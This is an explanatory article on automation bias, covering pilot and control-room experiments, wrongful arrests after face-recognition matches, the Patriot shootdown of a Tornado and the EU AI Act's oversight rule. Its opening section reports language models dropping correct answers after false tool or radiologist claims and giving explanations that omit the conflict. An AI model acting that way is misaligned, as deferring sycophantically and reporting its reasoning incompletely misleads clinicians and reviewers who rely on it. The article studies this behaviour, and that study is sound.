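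The models' explanations resemble the pilots' phantom memories. In one case, Opus 5 first wrote that the diaphragm had its normal domed shape, but after receiving the false finding attributed to a radiologist, it wrote that the same image showed the dome had been lost. When a model gave up a right answer, its explanation almost never mentioned a conflict with the finding it had received.

In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested a wider range of language models and found that the effect of a false message depends on whether it reassures or warns. They asked the models to judge whether pieces of C and C++ code contained a security flaw, and gave them notes in the style of a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. Some notes falsely said that flawed code contained a safety check, while others falsely said that repaired code lacked one.

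False assurances reduced accuracy. The model deepseek-chat found 75% of the flaws with true notes and 64% with false assurances about the same operations. The largest drop among the eleven model configurations was 19 percentage points. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy, and they raised deepseek-chat's accuracy on repaired code from 67% to 79%. An alarm seems to have prompted the model to look for the supposedly missing check and find it. An assurance is a message about the specific case, so clearing flawed code because of it is a commission error.

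Deepseek-chat disputed 80% of the false alarms in its answers but only 28% of the false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked it in a separate step to compare each claim with the code, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances. So it could usually identify false assurances but often didn't check unless asked, which looks much like short-circuited analysis.

In the main experiment, the model did not give an answer before seeing the notes. In a variant, it first judged the code alone, but this gave it little protection, since its accuracy under false assurances was only about five points higher than in the standard version.

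The radiologists in Bernstein and colleagues' experiment showed the opposite pattern, losing more of their correct answers to false alarms than to false all-clears. One possible reason is that missing a cancer does more harm than a false alarm. Another may be that false alarms are harder to disprove than false all-clears on X-rays, but easier in code. A model can disprove an alarm about missing code by finding one line, whereas a radiologist has to be satisfied that nothing on the chest X-ray is suspicious. The verification results count partly against this second explanation, because deepseek-chat refuted individual assurances almost as often as individual alarms. But each function came with several claims, and the model refuted every alarm for 48 of the 57 repaired functions but every assurance for only 36 of the 57 flawed ones.

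People and AI agents can therefore both give up a correct answer or skip an available check because of a false message, though not necessarily for the same reasons. A language model may give way because its training rewarded agreement with users, and a statement attributed to a radiologist looks much like a statement from a user. None of these experiments measured anything in the models that corresponds to fatigue, fear of blame or the wish to save effort. A remedy that works on people may fail on models, and vice versa.

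The errors can also combine when a person relies on an agent that relies on a tool. When Haiku 4.5 gave up a right answer in the false-tool condition, 40% of its explanations didn't mention the tool. A doctor reading one of these explanations would see a confident account of the image, with no hint that the tool's finding needed checking.

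## What has happened when false prompts were acted on outside the laboratory?

False prompts have led soldiers to shoot down a friendly aircraft and police to jail innocent people. These cases are harder to judge than the experiments, in which researchers made sure that accurate evidence against the prompt was easy to find. To decide whether someone made a commission error, we need to know what the aid signalled, what contrary evidence the person could have found, and how long they had.

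### A Tornado mistaken for a missile

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Army Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members instantly. According to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the RAF inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the battery's crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their radar indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters, was heading straight for them. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

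The battery did check whether the object was a friendly aircraft. Military aircraft carry "identification friend or foe" (IFF) equipment, which replies automatically to a coded radio signal. The battery sent the signal and got no reply. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. Coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted code, but the battery did not have it loaded.

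Checking for an identification friend or foe (IFF) reply could do little to expose a false prompt, because the Patriot's computer already treated a missing reply as one sign of a hostile missile. The missing reply seemed to confirm the computer's classification, but it had also contributed to that classification.

Better evidence existed, but the crew could not easily get it. Much of their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only through a radio relay with another battery. If they had held their fire, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. They could not have known that, and if the target had been a missile, waiting might have killed them.

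The inquiry listed eight contributory factors and found that the crew had followed their rules of engagement. It criticised those rules and the classification criteria, which were much too broad for the known Iraqi threat. It also criticised the training, which taught crews to react quickly and trust the system but did not focus on identifying false alarms. A separate US report, quoted by FlightGlobal, also found that the crew had acted "in accordance with existing procedures". Soon after the loss of the Tornado, a Patriot killed a second allied pilot, Nathan White of the US Navy (The Register, 2004).

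### Arrests after false face matches

On 17 September 2023, face recognition software at a casino in Reno, Nevada, reported a "100% match" between a customer, Jason Killinger, and a man the casino had banned for sleeping inside. Killinger's driving licence gave a different name from the banned man's. He says he also tried to show a police officer, Richard Jager, other identification, a pay stub and his vehicle registration.

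Jager noticed the conflict. In body camera footage quoted in Our Town Reno's *City of Reno Now Faces Possible Liability*, he says Killinger could have a "doppelgänger", but then argues that a reasonable person would see one man with "two different IDs with two different names". He arrested Killinger, whose fingerprints later cleared him.

The footage is unusually good evidence because it recorded Jager's reasoning before he knew he was wrong. The pilots in the false-fire experiment explained their decisions only afterwards, and many remembered signs of fire that had never appeared. Jager had seen the contrary evidence and explained it away, so this is a clear case of discounting.

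Jager had also compared the photographs himself and found them "strikingly similar". But face recognition software selects people because they look like the suspect, so an innocent person it picks out will often pass a visual comparison too. The resemblance can also mislead a witness. ACLU of Florida's *Florida man sues police over wrongful arrest* describes a case in which police obtained a warrant for a man who lived more than 300 miles from the crime. They had a possible match from the software, and a restaurant employee had picked his photograph out of a line-up. His lawsuit argues that the line-up was unreliable because the software had already selected him for his resemblance to the suspect.

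An alibi is a better check because it doesn't depend on appearance. Angela Lipps, a Tennessee grandmother, spent more than five months in custody after software linked her to a bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota. She says she has never been there (MPR News, 2026). Her bank records showed purchases in Tennessee at the time of the alleged fraud (Reason, *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma*, 2026), and her lawyers told KQ2 that these records appeared to have been "readily available". She is suing the city and a detective for $10 million (TechSpot, *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake*, 2026).

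The match had come from the police in neighbouring West Fargo, whose software identified a "potential suspect with similar features". At a press conference in March 2026, Fargo's police chief admitted mistakes in the investigation and said his own department would not have allowed the use of that software.

People who pass on a match can leave out how uncertain it is. ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* describes a bank investigator who told police in two counties only that the suspect was "recognized" as a Ms Williams. She lived in Oklahoma, and the crimes took place in Maryland. Her social media posts carried location tags that could have cleared her, but the detectives did not try to find out where she had been. A detective who reads "recognized" may not realise that a machine made the identification, and can't tell how uncertain the match was.

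Two federal judges have reached different conclusions about officers' personal liability. The judge in Killinger's case gave Jager qualified immunity, which protects officials from some lawsuits, for the arrest, but allowed Killinger to sue the city as well. Other claims against Jager continue. Jager had testified that his department's custom was to accept matches from reputable businesses as identification, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*. He has since had training in face recognition and says he would not make the same decision again.

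In November 2026, a judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss a lawsuit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police had arrested for cheque fraud. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) quotes the judge's ruling that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The judge denied the detective immunity at this stage. According to Osorio's complaint, the department's policy treated face recognition matches only as leads, so the detective could not point to a custom like the one in Reno. The detective denies wrongdoing. A ruling this early in a case generally takes the plaintiff's account as true, so it doesn't establish what the detective checked.

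### A gun alert that staff had already cancelled

At 7:04 p.m. on 20 October 2025, software that searches security camera images for guns flagged Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. He was holding a bag of Doritos. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the sequence of events. Three safety officials reviewed the alert and cancelled it by 7:06. At 7:17 the principal, who had received the same alert, reported it to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. The first officer arrived at 7:23. Police pointed guns at Allen, handcuffed him and searched him.

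The principal therefore had about 11 minutes to see the cancellation. The state's inspector general for education investigated why the principal didn't see it sooner, and The Baltimore Banner describes the findings. The principal had opened the alert from a text message, paused the video and enlarged the image. On a phone, someone zooming in on the student's hand could overlook the cancellation message. The principal tried to contact safety staff, but noticed the cancellation only after police said they had cleared the grounds.

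The principal was not careless but, like Jager with his photographs, looked harder at the evidence behind the prompt when the evidence against it was elsewhere. In the prescribing experiment, a false alert similarly drew students towards the medicine it named and away from the others.

The alert passed from the principal to the school's officer and then to the precinct, and the officers sent to the school were responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. But one of the three officials who had cancelled the alert worked with the county police and knew it was false 17 minutes before the first officer arrived.

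The inspector general recommended more training, a review of how many people receive alerts, and using the software's own app instead of text messages so that everyone sees alerts in the same format. The investigation found no evidence that the software was racially biased, though the family of Allen, who is Black, still believes that race was a factor. The inspector general also warned that the school system loses control of an alert once police are involved, according to WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*. The schools superintendent had said that the program "did what it was supposed to do", which was to raise an alert for people to review.

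### An officer who did not believe the warning

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, followed by four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the early-warning centre, had a few minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He told them it was a false alarm. Investigators later blamed sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

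Petrov couldn't disprove the warning. Ground radar showed nothing, but real missiles might not yet have come within its range. In interviews years later, he said he had doubted anyone would start a nuclear war with only five missiles and had distrusted the system because it was new, but had been far from certain. So he relied mostly on his knowledge of what a real attack should look like and how the system might fail. The Patriot crew's training gave them little of either kind of knowledge, because it taught them to recognise generic threats and to trust their system.

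We should be cautious about Petrov's reasons, because they come mainly from his own recollections. The three officials at Kenwood are a less dramatic but better documented example of people rejecting a false prompt. They dismissed the gun alert within two minutes. Reviewing alerts was their job, and they had the authority to cancel one.

### Which of these were commission errors?

The definition requires that the person could have reached evidence against the prompt. On that basis, the cases differ a good deal.

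| Who acted on the prompt | Contrary evidence within reach | Time available | Commission error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reno police officer | Identification in another name | No obvious deadline | Yes |
| Detectives in the Lipps and Williams cases | Bank records; location tags | No obvious deadline | Probably, if they knew that software had made the match |
| Kenwood principal | A cancellation message on the phone | About 11 minutes | Yes, though the phone display may have hidden it |
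| Police sent to Kenwood | Little before they reached the student | 6 minutes or less | No, they acted on a person's report |
| Patriot crew | Possibly a fuller picture of the airspace, by radio relay | About 1 minute | Doubtful |

Kahn and colleagues use the Patriot as their example of a commission error. The crew followed a wrong prompt, but they had very little to check it against. Their case also differs somewhat from that of pilots who must obey a collision warning, because the rules allowed the crew to fire in self-defence but did not require it. The larger mistakes came earlier, when people chose the classification criteria, planned the training and put the battery into operation without its communications equipment.

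Having more time doesn't guarantee that people will check better. Kahn and colleagues also describe the British Post Office scandal, in which a faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, who run local post offices. Prosecutions continued for years despite substantial evidence that the system was at fault. Accepting the system's figures meant believing that hundreds of sub-postmasters had committed theft or fraud.

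### Why accident reports can't give a rate

The rate of commission errors is the number of wrong prompts people followed divided by the number of wrong prompts they received. Accident reports cover only some of the wrong prompts that were followed, and usually give no count of those received. Suppose two police forces each made ten known wrongful arrests after false face matches. If one force received 50 false matches and the other 5,000, their error rates would be 20% and 0.2%, but a list of wrongful arrests would show ten for each.

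When someone follows a correct prompt without checking it, there is usually no record that the check was skipped. A detective who arrests people on a match alone may be right most of the time, and nobody investigates how carefully he confirmed a correct identification. We therefore can't tell from the known cases whether the officers were unusually careless or were doing what their colleagues do every day. Jager's testimony suggests the latter was true in Reno.

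Known wrongful arrests also tend to be those in which strong evidence contradicted the match. Killinger had his fingerprints, Lipps had her bank records, and Osorio could show that he was not at the bank when someone presented the cheque. An innocent person who was home alone at the time is much less likely to prove the match wrong, and the arrest may never be recorded as wrongful. The published cases therefore probably undercount arrests based on false matches and make those matches seem easier to disprove than they usually are.

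Baltimore County comes closest to providing the missing number. Its schools have received thousands of gun alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% required a call to the police. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, at least 1,980 alerts needed no police response. The reports describe only one of these, the Kenwood alert, as ending with guns drawn. These figures reflect the whole system, including its reviewers, but they don't give a commission error rate, because someone who believed a false alert and locked a classroom door for ten minutes would probably not appear in any report.

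Hindsight makes the cases that do appear harder to judge fairly, because people who know how an event ended tend to overestimate how predictable it was. WMAR-2 News' *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert* reports that several officers studied the image from the alert after searching Allen and concluded that it looked more like a bag than a gun, but by then they knew he had no gun. The three officials who cancelled the alert did so before anyone had searched him, so their decision is much better evidence that a person could have recognised the mistake from the image.

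The same problem affects how we judge Petrov. If the five missiles had been real, an inquiry would have found that a satellite system built to detect launches had detected five, and that the duty officer had overruled it on a hunch.

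## What keeps people from acting on a prompt too soon?

Letting people see an aid give a wrong prompt before they depend on it seems to reduce commission errors more than any instruction from researchers. Lessons about automation bias have helped students but not professional pilots, and adding a second crew member has helped neither group. The remedies that work tend to reduce either commission errors or omission errors, but not both.

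### Lessons, labels and a second person

Skitka's second experiment with the flight task tested three remedies at once. Of the 144 students, 48 worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. In each pair, the pilot steered and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch for events while working through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's navigation and radio work. Half of the crews saw the word "Verify" with every directive from the aid.

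Everyone learned that the aid was good but fallible and that the gauges and map were always right. The rest of the training came in three versions, each given to 32 crews, counting a student working alone as a crew of one.

| What the training added | Average commission errors, out of 6 | Share of wrong directives followed |
|---|---|---|
| You can check the aid's directives | 3.84 | 64% |
| You must check them | 3.31 | 55% |
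| You must check them, and these are the two errors people make with aids | 2.59 | 43% |

Skitka concluded that the lesson about the two errors worked and that the order to check did not. Her figures support the first conclusion better than the second. Compared with normal training, the lesson, which came with the order, prevented 1.25 errors out of six, and the true effect is probably between about 0.4 and 2.1. The order alone prevented about 0.5, and its true effect could be anything from a small increase in errors to a reduction of about 1.5. The difference between the two was only 0.7, which could easily be due to chance, so we can't tell how much the lesson added to the order.

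The evidence for an effect of training is also weaker than it looks. Skitka gives the test statistic as 12.80, but her means and standard deviations imply about 3.8. She may have reported the variation between the groups, which comes to about 12.6, without dividing it by the variation within them. Chance alone would produce differences this large about 3% of the time. The effect is probably real, but its exact size is too uncertain to plan a training programme around.

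Adding a second person made no significant difference to the number of errors. Company can make people try harder, but it can also lead to social loafing. Crews followed about 54% of the wrong directives overall. If each member of a pair had checked independently and spoken up, the pair would have made an error only when both missed the contradiction, which would have happened about 29% of the time (0.54 × 0.54). That would have cut the average from 3.25 errors to about 1.8, a drop that an experiment of this size would almost certainly have detected. The co-pilots either noticed the problem too late to stop the pilot from pressing the button or didn't check at all, because they had sums to do or thought the pilot was checking.

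The "Verify" label made no significant difference either. It appeared with both correct and incorrect directives, so it did not show students which ones to doubt.

None of the three remedies significantly reduced omission errors. This is unsurprising for the label, which appeared only when the aid gave a directive. Pairs missed about as many unannounced events as students working alone, although a second person should have been more useful when the aid was silent.

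Publications from this project disagree about which error the lesson reduced. A 1998 conference abstract, which summarised this study and a parallel one on pilots, says that the lesson reduced omission errors in students. The 2000 article by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick says that it reduced commission errors but not omission errors. The full report to NASA supports the article. It gives the average number of commission errors for each kind of training and says that training had no significant effect on omissions, so the 1998 abstract most likely contains a slip.

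The parallel study, *Aircrews and automation bias* (Mosier, 2001), gave professional aircrews explicit training about automation bias and display prompts to verify the aid's information, and found no effect of either. All of the pilots flew in crews of two, so the comparison with pilots flying alone relied on earlier experiments. The best predictors of how pilots performed were how well they did on a control flight and how important the event was. Some pilots may have been more careful or more skilled than others, a difference that the short training did not change.

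According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Even the best-trained students followed 43% of the wrong directives, though the lesson seems to have reduced commission errors by about a third, at least among students.

### Holding people accountable

People often think more carefully when they expect to justify a decision to someone else. In the false-fire experiment, however, Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that only pilots who felt accountable made fewer errors, regardless of what they had been told. Mosier and colleagues had described in 1996 the same pattern in students and pilots.

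This doesn't show that employers can reduce errors by making people feel accountable. Conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more, without the feeling causing the checking. Researchers also measured the feeling after the flights, when a pilot who had just checked everything had good reason to report a strong sense of responsibility. And the benefit for pilots was limited to omission errors.

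The best evidence that imposing accountability helps comes from students. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found lower rates of automation bias among students held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Students who take part for course credit start with much less at stake than airline pilots, who already answer to an employer and a regulator for every flight. An experimenter's instruction may therefore add very little for pilots.

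Accountability could also make commission errors more common if the blame falls unevenly. Suppose a school principal will lose their job for ignoring a true gun alert but face only an awkward conversation for acting on a false one. Reminding the principal of this will make them act sooner. To encourage checking, the school would have to hold the principal accountable for looking at the available evidence, whether the alert was true or false.

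### Practice with an aid that fails

All of Skitka's students knew the aid could fail. Researchers in Berlin tested whether it helps to experience a failure as well. They used AutoCAMS, the control-room simulation in which operators click to reveal each reading.

In an experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), the aid gave some of the 24 participants wrong diagnoses during training, while the others were only told that it might fail. The first group later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly. About 21% of all participants, or roughly five people, followed a wrong diagnosis in the test, according to Manzey and colleagues. Because so few people made this error, the experiment is stronger evidence that such training increases checking than that it prevents commission errors.

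In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, published the same year, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested practice with the opposite failure, in which the aid does not announce a fault. They trained 24 engineering students and excluded one who did not follow the procedure. For about half of the students, the aid failed to announce two of the ten faults in training. The experimenters told these students after each session how well they had detected the faults, so that nobody could overlook the aid's failures. The other students trained with an aid that announced every fault, and they received only a warning.

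The test lasted 100 minutes and included 14 faults. The aid stayed silent for the tenth and thirteenth, and gave a wrong diagnosis for the fourteenth.

| | Students who had met silent failures in training | Students who had only been warned |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute when no alarm was on | 19.1 | 14.4 |
| Omission errors at the first silent failure | 18% | 80% |
| Omission errors at the second silent failure | 18% | 22% |
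| Commission errors at the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

Practice with silent failures greatly reduced omission errors the first time the aid was silent. The percentages correspond to errors by 2 of 11 students who had practiced and 8 of 10 who had been warned, which suggests that the comparison leaves out two warned students. Even if both had noticed the fault, the gap would be 18% to 67%. By the second silent failure, the warned students had caught up, apparently because they had learned the same lesson from the first.

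Practice with silent failures did not reduce commission errors. The two groups also checked the aid's diagnoses equally well before its first failure in the test, opening about 60% of the relevant readings. This is the fairest comparison, because both groups had experienced silent failures by the time the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. Even though the aid had just missed two faults, 74% of the students still accepted its wrong diagnosis of the next one.

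Bahner and colleagues concluded that people judge each function of an aid separately. Someone who has learned not to trust its silence may still trust its diagnoses. The earlier experiment suggests that the reverse is also true, because people who had seen wrong diagnoses did not check more readings while the aid was silent. A training course therefore has to include both kinds of failure. If an aid also recommends treatments, the course should include wrong recommendations too.

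The students who made one kind of error were no more likely to make the other. This counts against the idea that both errors come from a single lapse in vigilance, but the test is weak because only about six of the 23 students avoided the commission error.

The strongest evidence that practice prevents commission errors comes from the later AutoCAMS experiment, in which the error rate fell from 20.4% to 4.5% after one early wrong diagnosis. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey explain the benefit in *Misuse of automation* with two opposing feedback loops. Each time an aid is right, a person who skipped part of the check sees no bad result and has a reason to skip more next time. A failure has the opposite effect, and a stronger one. In this task, the students who had seen an early failure opened more of the necessary readings but took no longer, on average, to decide whether to accept a diagnosis.

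We don't know how long the effect lasts. The longest sessions in that experiment took two hours, and students in them saw 20 correct diagnoses after the early failure. A radiologist might see thousands of correct results before the next wrong one. Hospitals could repeat the practice every few months, but none of these experiments tested how often people would need it.

Trainers could also show people too many failures. When Dixon and colleagues gave students an aid with many false alarms, the students became slow to respond to true alarms. A course that consists mostly of failures could teach people that a good aid is a poor one, so trainers would need to tell them how often the aid fails in normal use. Practice also can't fully stop people from looking at a reading without taking it in. They need to practise opening the reading and comparing it with what it should be if the diagnosis is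 right.

### Showing the evidence and the doubt

In Skitka's written scenarios, students who saw the computer's message and the gauge readings side by side showed no general preference for the computer. This suggests that displaying contrary evidence as prominently as the prompt could prevent some commission errors. For example, a fire message could appear beside the engine's temperature and the state of the other fire indicators.

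But the AutoCAMS students had the contrary readings on their screens, and many still accepted the wrong diagnosis. A better display might show the mismatch. If the aid diagnosed a blocked valve, for example, the screen could show the actual flow next to the flow expected from a blocked valve. This can help only to a limited extent, because an aid that could always detect such a mismatch would seldom give the wrong diagnosis. The display would be most useful when the aid can list the evidence but a person is better at judging it.

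Showing how confident the aid is could help people decide which prompts to check, which a permanent "Verify" label can't do. A changing confidence display helped the pilots in McGuirl and Sarter's icing experiment. Suppose that an aid gives 100 prompts, of which six are wrong, and marks 20 as doubtful, including five of the wrong ones. A quarter of the doubtful prompts are wrong, compared with about 1% of the rest. Someone who checks only the doubtful prompts makes a fifth as many checks as someone who checks them all, and can still catch five of the six mistakes.

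The sixth mistake becomes more dangerous, though, because the aid displays high confidence in it, which gives the user a good reason not to check. A confidence display is therefore only as useful as the aid's ability to detect when it might be wrong. It also does little to prevent omission errors unless the aid can display uncertainty when it gives no prompt.

Explanations are riskier because they can make a wrong prompt more convincing. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' 2026 dermatology experiment seldom gave up a right answer unless they thought a cited passage supported the assistant's wrong one. An explanation is most useful when it directs the user to something they can check, such as a particular spot on an X-ray, and the check could show that the aid is wrong.

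### Deciding first, or waiting

Designers can also delay when a person can accept a prompt. Researchers call this cognitive forcing, because it is meant to make people think before they respond. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three versions with 199 participants. Depending on the design, people had to record their own decision before seeing the AI's advice, wait for the advice to appear, or ask for it if they wanted it. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations alone did. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, and the benefit was larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking.

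Deciding before seeing the prompt should keep people from acting on it without assessing the case themselves. It offers less protection once the prompt arrives. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study all recorded an answer first, but they still abandoned about a third of their correct answers when the assistant was wrong. In Liu and Gao's 2026 tests, judging the code first also did little to protect a language model from false assurances. The model caught far more of them when asked to compare each claim with the code.

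A forced delay gives people time to check but doesn't make them use it. The delay may work best when agreeing quickly saves no time, as with the control-room aid that always waited before starting a repair.

Delays apply to right prompts as well as wrong ones, so the total time spent waiting can be long. Suppose that an aid gives 1,000 prompts, of which 60 are wrong, and that a 30-second delay on each prompt cuts the share of wrong prompts people follow from 64% to 43%, the same drop as in Skitka's training experiment. (The size of the delay and its effect are invented.) The delay would prevent about 13 commission errors and add 500 minutes of waiting, or about 40 minutes for each error prevented. That would be well worthwhile for a decision to arrest someone, but not for a warning about a misspelt address.

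The delay could also make people reject more of the 940 correct prompts. If rejecting a correct prompt were as harmful as following a wrong one, rejecting another 1.3% of the correct prompts would cancel the benefit. Lessons and instructions could have the same drawback. Skitka compared only omission and commission errors across her training groups, so we don't know whether the students who learned to distrust wrong directives also began to ignore right ones.

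A delay that begins with a prompt can't prevent an omission error, because there is no prompt to start it. Deciding before seeing the aid's result is more promising. A doctor who has to examine every scan before seeing the software's result will look for a tumour whether or not the software marks one. But the doctor could still come to doubt a faint shadow if the software doesn't mark it.

### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

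The European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems, including safety components of some products, as well as systems used in areas such as education, asylum and criminal proceedings. Under Article 14, providers, the organisations that develop these systems, must make effective oversight possible, including by enabling overseers to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the system's output, which the Act calls automation bias. According to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025), this is the only psychological bias the Act names, and it seems to be the first cognitive bias named in EU law.

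The training experiments suggest that awareness gives limited protection. Skitka's lesson reduced students' commission errors by only about a third and did not reduce their omission errors. Similar training had no detectable effect on professional aircrews, who are probably a better guide to how trained overseers will behave. Knowing the correct rule did not help the pilots in the false-fire experiment either.

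The Act also asks overseers to *remain* aware, which is harder than becoming aware. Skitka tested her students right after the lesson, but an overseer might read a warning about automation bias on their first day and then approve correct recommendations for a year. They have far more time to forget the warning, and each correct recommendation reinforces the habit of not checking.

It is also unclear how well the Act's wording covers omission errors, because a recommendation is plainly an output but the absence of an alert may not be. A provider could read the duty as applying only to wrong recommendations, although the AutoCAMS results show that people need separate preparation for when an aid gives no alert.

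**The division of duties is a further difficulty.** Providers must enable awareness, and deployers, the organisations that use the systems, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this division doesn't match the causes of automation bias, which include a person's motivation and the organisation they work in as well as the system's design. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but the hospital or police force decides how many cases each person handles in an hour and whether anyone gets into trouble for overruling the software.

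Practice with a failing aid needs both the provider and the deployer. The provider knows how the system tends to fail and can supply realistic cases with wrong outputs and missed problems. The deployer has to give its staff time to work through them. The wording that Laux and Ruschemeier quote doesn't require such practice, but it allows it as a way to make people aware of automation bias. The European Parliament had earlier cited experiments on this bias and called for appropriate training and safety by design to overcome it. The introductory recitals of the final Act no longer explain the risk in this way.

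Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards that will help companies apply the Act should refer to current research on automation bias. They also question whether requiring awareness of the bias is enough, and ask whether the law should regulate the risk directly. In addition to a notice, a standard based on the experiments would require overseers to practise with wrong prompts and with no prompt at all, and would require a test of whether they then check more often.

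Such practice cases could also help with enforcement. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that automation bias is hard to prove, partly because many decisions have no known right answer to judge the overseer against. In a planted case, the organisation knows the answer in advance. If it also gives the same cases to some overseers without the system's output, it can measure how many of the mistakes overseers would have made anyway.
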